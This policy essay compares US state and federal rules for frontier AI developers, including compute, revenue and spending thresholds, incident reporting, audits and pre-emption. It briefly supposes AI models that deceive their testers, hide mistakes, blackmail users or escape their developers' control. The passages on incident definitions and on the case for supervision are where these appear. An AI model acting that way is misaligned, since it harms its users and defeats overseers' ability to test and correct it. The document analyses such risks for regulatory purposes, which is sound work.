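California came close to adopting a model-based rule in 2024. SB 1047, Scott Wiener's earlier bill, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, which would take 10,000 chips, each doing a million billion calculations a second, nearly four months. Developers would have had to submit plans for preventing "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to avoid them. The attorney general could have sued those who failed to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

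SB 1047's supporters set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, on the assumption that more training makes a model more capable. Nobody had evidence that models become dangerous at that point. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason through a problem before answering. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell short of the threshold. Models of this kind do better when they run more calculations before answering, but SB 1047 counted only the calculations used in training. Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon released reasoning models too.

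Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ calculations on its main training run, another 1.5 × 10²⁵ to repeat part of the run after a fault, and 1 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write practice problems for the new one. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the model is over the threshold only if both extras count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several such questions, including whether a regulator would have to count every calculation that users cause if a model keeps learning after its release. States could answer these questions differently, and a company near the threshold would prefer whichever answer kept it below.

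The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, point out that developers can estimate training compute before they start, so they know in advance whether a law will apply. Their main worry is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Successive drafts of SB 1047 addressed this problem in opposite ways. The May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ calculations in 2024, so that the law would still apply to models that needed less compute. The final version dropped that test and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so that the law would not extend to ordinary companies as computing became cheaper. The May version would probably have covered later models like o1-mini, but the final one probably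 would not have.

A legislature could instead impose duties on any developer whose model has dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or helping to make a weapon. But developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, because finding one would bring new duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this disincentive especially harmful now, because most of what the public knows about the risks comes from the developers' own tests.

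### When a job advertisement is a high-risk use

Use-based rules avoid the counting problem, but they can apply to a great many people. Texas legislators considered one, HB 1709, until March 2025, and at least a dozen other states had similar bills. HB 1709 would have required a risk-management plan and an impact assessment from any company, other than a small business, that developed, distributed or used AI for decisions materially affecting someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance, healthcare or education.

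The bill defined "decision" to include small choices that lead up to a large one. A social media site's algorithm chooses who sees a job advertisement, so a company might have needed an impact assessment to post one there, and another if a chatbot had helped write the job description. A sensible judge might have rejected this reading, but companies could not have counted on that. If 100,000 employers each spent 20 hours on the paperwork, the total would be two million hours, or about a year's work for 1,000 people. Ten frontier developers could each employ 50 people on compliance for a year with half as much labor.

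Much of this effort would also fall on people who could not reduce the most serious risks. A loan officer cannot tell whether a model learned during training to deceive its testers, and if the model tries to blackmail its users, she may be the victim. Use-based rules make more sense for risks that come from how a system is used, such as an employer's software rejecting too many female applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some use-based rules may be necessary, and they limit their own proposal to the most capable general-purpose systems.

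### Why banks are a better model than drugs

American law regulates medicines mainly product by product, and banks largely company by company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think each approach suits its industry. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a manufacturer's actions do not usually make a pill already on the pharmacy shelf more dangerous. A bank can become unsafe overnight if its internal processes fail. They argue that a widely used AI system is more like a bank, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer keeps changing the software around the model.

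Some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It might also own two models that are each fairly safe but could together help someone make a weapon, such as a skilled agent with no knowledge of dangerous pathogens and a weak model with extensive knowledge of them. A rule applied to each model separately would miss all of these dangers.

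Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research to develop broadly capable AI, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They chose spending because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and because spending is easier for legislators without technical training to understand. A high threshold also spares start-ups and lets a small agency concentrate on a few companies.

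An entity-based rule also does not need to define a "new model". Suppose a developer makes forty small updates in a year, and by the end its system can do things it could not do at the start. Under a model-based rule, the developer's lawyers might plausibly argue that none of the updates created a new model. If the company instead had to report every three months on any new abilities it had found, it would not matter whether an update counted as a new model.

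Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose which duties should follow from their trigger, and say they may disagree with each other about that. A light law would require a developer to disclose its tests and its riskiest activities. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest would copy nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspections.

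Spending can also be hard to count. An accountant would have to decide, for example, how to treat an engineer who works half the week on a chatbot and half on ranking advertisements. Such decisions matter little for Anthropic, which has $417 billion of lease commitments, but they would matter for a company spending $950 million. The law would also cover ordinary banks and carmakers if they began spending $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI, unless the legislature raised the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such revisions to be rarer than for a compute threshold, which seems right but depends on how fast AI spending grows.

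### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have passed laws that set thresholds for both the model and its developer. California's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A *large* frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. New York's legislature had first passed a version that covered companies spending more than $100 million on computing power to train such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The governor signed that bill in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for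 Frontier AI Models*).

In all three states, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model on matters such as the model's intended uses. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

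Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what they do about the results and how they protect their models from theft. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside testers. They must also send officials regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

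The table draws on that copy of SB 53, on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Compute trigger (frontier developer) | More than 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same |
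| Added revenue trigger (large frontier developer) | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly independent audit | None | None | Large developers, from 2028 |
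| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, but the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed a problem would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

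Three invented companies show whom these triggers reach:

| | Atlas | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations to train its best model | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $100 million | $800 million |
| Yearly spending on AI research | $8 billion | $2 billion | $300 million |
| Status under the three state laws | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered |
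| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Atlas owes every duty. Birch is a start-up that has raised billions but sells very little, much like Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in 2024 and raised about $3 billion before it had a product. Birch must publish the short reports and disclose incidents, but it does not need a safety framework, even though its model may be as dangerous as Atlas's. The penalties for breaking these duties also apply only to large developers, so the three laws set no fine for Birch if it hides an incident. In California, general law might fill that gap through the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta used against OpenAI.

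Cedar has a general-purpose model that is extremely good at designing viruses. Neither the state laws nor Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it. The EU's AI Act, with a compute threshold ten times lower, would cover it if Cedar sold the model in the EU. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A legislature could copy that idea, but it would have to guess which kinds of data will prove dangerous.

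The statutes' definitions also help to explain why the Hugging Face attack was not clearly covered. An incident counts only if theft of a model or loss of control over one kills or injures someone, if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows such a risk has grown. A break-in that injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage would qualify only if the deception clause applied. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, so their shorter deadlines would not have led to an earlier report of this attack.

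The audit is Illinois's largest addition to what California requires. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that made pollution auditors lenient in Gujarat. The statute forbids financial stakes between the two and payments that depend on the result, but an auditor could still go easy on a company, hoping to be hired again next year. The audit tests whether the company has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily.

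*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. A defender of premise 5 could fairly ask what such laws add. SB 53 itself acknowledges that the main developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, although it calls their reporting inconsistent. General law could already punish a company that lied to customers about its framework. The new laws also require large developers to have a framework, and let the attorney general penalise one that breaks its own. But a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it can apply to, so fear of bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

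### Small, foreign and divided companies

Cedar illustrates the objection Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. If the cost of building a model with some dangerous ability halves every year, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost $125 million in three years, far below their threshold. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies may also come to pose a catastrophic risk, and the state may then need another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer. They think strict limits on who may own powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they would spend heavily on making infrastructure harder to attack. They would also keep the entity-based rule, because the newest dangers would still tend to appear first at the largest developers.

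The comparison with banks works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot withdraw the model or repair it on other people's computers. The model is then like a pill that has left the factory, so the case for checking each product before release is stronger for open models than for a chatbot the developer can still correct. Rules on developers also do little about people who alter a published model. Someone who used little computing power to fine-tune one and remove its safeguards would probably not count as a frontier developer, because the laws define the term by the computing power a developer itself uses.

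Many of these models come from abroad. In January 2025, DeepSeek published an open reasoning model in the style of o1, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The RAISE Act covers frontier models operating even partly in New York, so in principle it can apply to a Chinese developer. But a judge would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets, and could not remove copies already on people's machines.

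A company might also divide itself to stay below a threshold. If it split $2.4 billion of research spending equally among three subsidiaries, each would spend $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording does not mention affiliates, but they point out that bank regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and that courts sometimes do the same. With so few companies at the frontier, they expect such attempts to be obvious. The state laws address the problem for revenue by including affiliates' revenue in the total. A start-up that depends on a large company for money and computers, but is not under its control, would be a harder case.

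### The case for supervising developers

A trigger determines which companies are covered, but not whether they should only have to publish documents or should face something like bank supervision. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article published by the research group GovAI, proposes three conditions for giving officials the discretion that supervision requires: no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risk that officials will misuse their discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. The article concludes that supervising developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets these conditions.

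The first condition is the easiest to defend. Suppose a developer notices in March that its newest model sometimes hides mistakes from testers, and plans to let the model write security software in April. A rule written two years earlier might not cover this behaviour, and the next regular summary of internal risks might arrive too late. A supervisor with access to the company could read the test records and ask for another test before April.

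The third condition is harder to meet. Supervision restrained savings banks, but their examiners could compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, and no such standard exists for a model's honesty. An AI supervisor might therefore be better at gathering information than at deciding what orders to give. Such a supervisor would still be worth having, but this limitation is a reason to begin with access and reporting, and to let officials stop a model only on stated grounds.

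Whether the second condition holds depends partly on regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they regulate. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, got its budget from fees paid by the savings banks it oversaw, and Washington Mutual alone supplied 12% to 15% of that budget. The agency repeatedly found serious weaknesses at Washington Mutual but did little about them, and in 2008 it became the largest bank failure in American history. New York and Illinois will also charge large AI developers for the cost of running the states' schemes. If five companies shared the cost equally, each would pay 20%. This dependence is less dangerous because the developers could not switch regulators, as savings banks could by changing their type of charter. Staffing is a bigger worry, because anyone able to judge a frontier model could probably earn far more by working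 for its developer.

Private assessors would have a similar conflict of interest if developers could choose among them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the checks at first and gradually hand them over to approved private firms, while always keeping the power to act itself. The Institute for Security and Technology also examines a plan for mandatory tests by CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models. Under this plan, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would achieve little if CAISI had too few staff to finish its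 tests.

New York has so far come closest to bank-style supervision, because it put its new AI office inside the department that regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules and ask for further reports, but the RAISE Act does not give it a bank examiner's powers.

### Washington and the states

The companies these laws cover operate nationwide, so the law firm guide *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard. When he signed SB 315, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported.

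Federal politicians have tried several times to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but Congress can override one, and so can an agency using powers Congress has given it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

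Attitudes in Washington changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that the White House had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to pre-empt state safety laws. In June the president signed an order creating voluntary reviews of the cyber risks of advanced models (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026).

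The same week, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that its main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and that for three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models while leaving states free to regulate their use and deployment. Under that division, Texas could have passed HB 1709, but California would probably have lost much of SB 53. Whether California could have kept SB 53's reports on internal use is less clear, because developers now use their models to build the next ones.

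Groups from industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good as written. On 23 July Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, points out that the bill's trigger includes spending on development, so it would cover laboratories with little revenue. Birch would therefore have the duties of a large developer. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, a new under secretary at the Commerce Department would receive incident reports, write minimum requirements for safety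 frameworks, and license the private bodies that check developers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's narrower pre-emption and stronger audits.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Even without such a law, the government has influenced who gets the most capable models, as when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. A voluntary review can also delay a release if a company would rather wait than anger officials who buy its products. Nobody has to publish the reasons for such a delay, and the company has no decision it can appeal. Without AI-specific rules, decisions about releases may therefore fall to whichever officials have the most leverage over the company rather than to courts and ordinary regulators.

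Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) say this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though they expect differences between state laws to remain. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce theirs.
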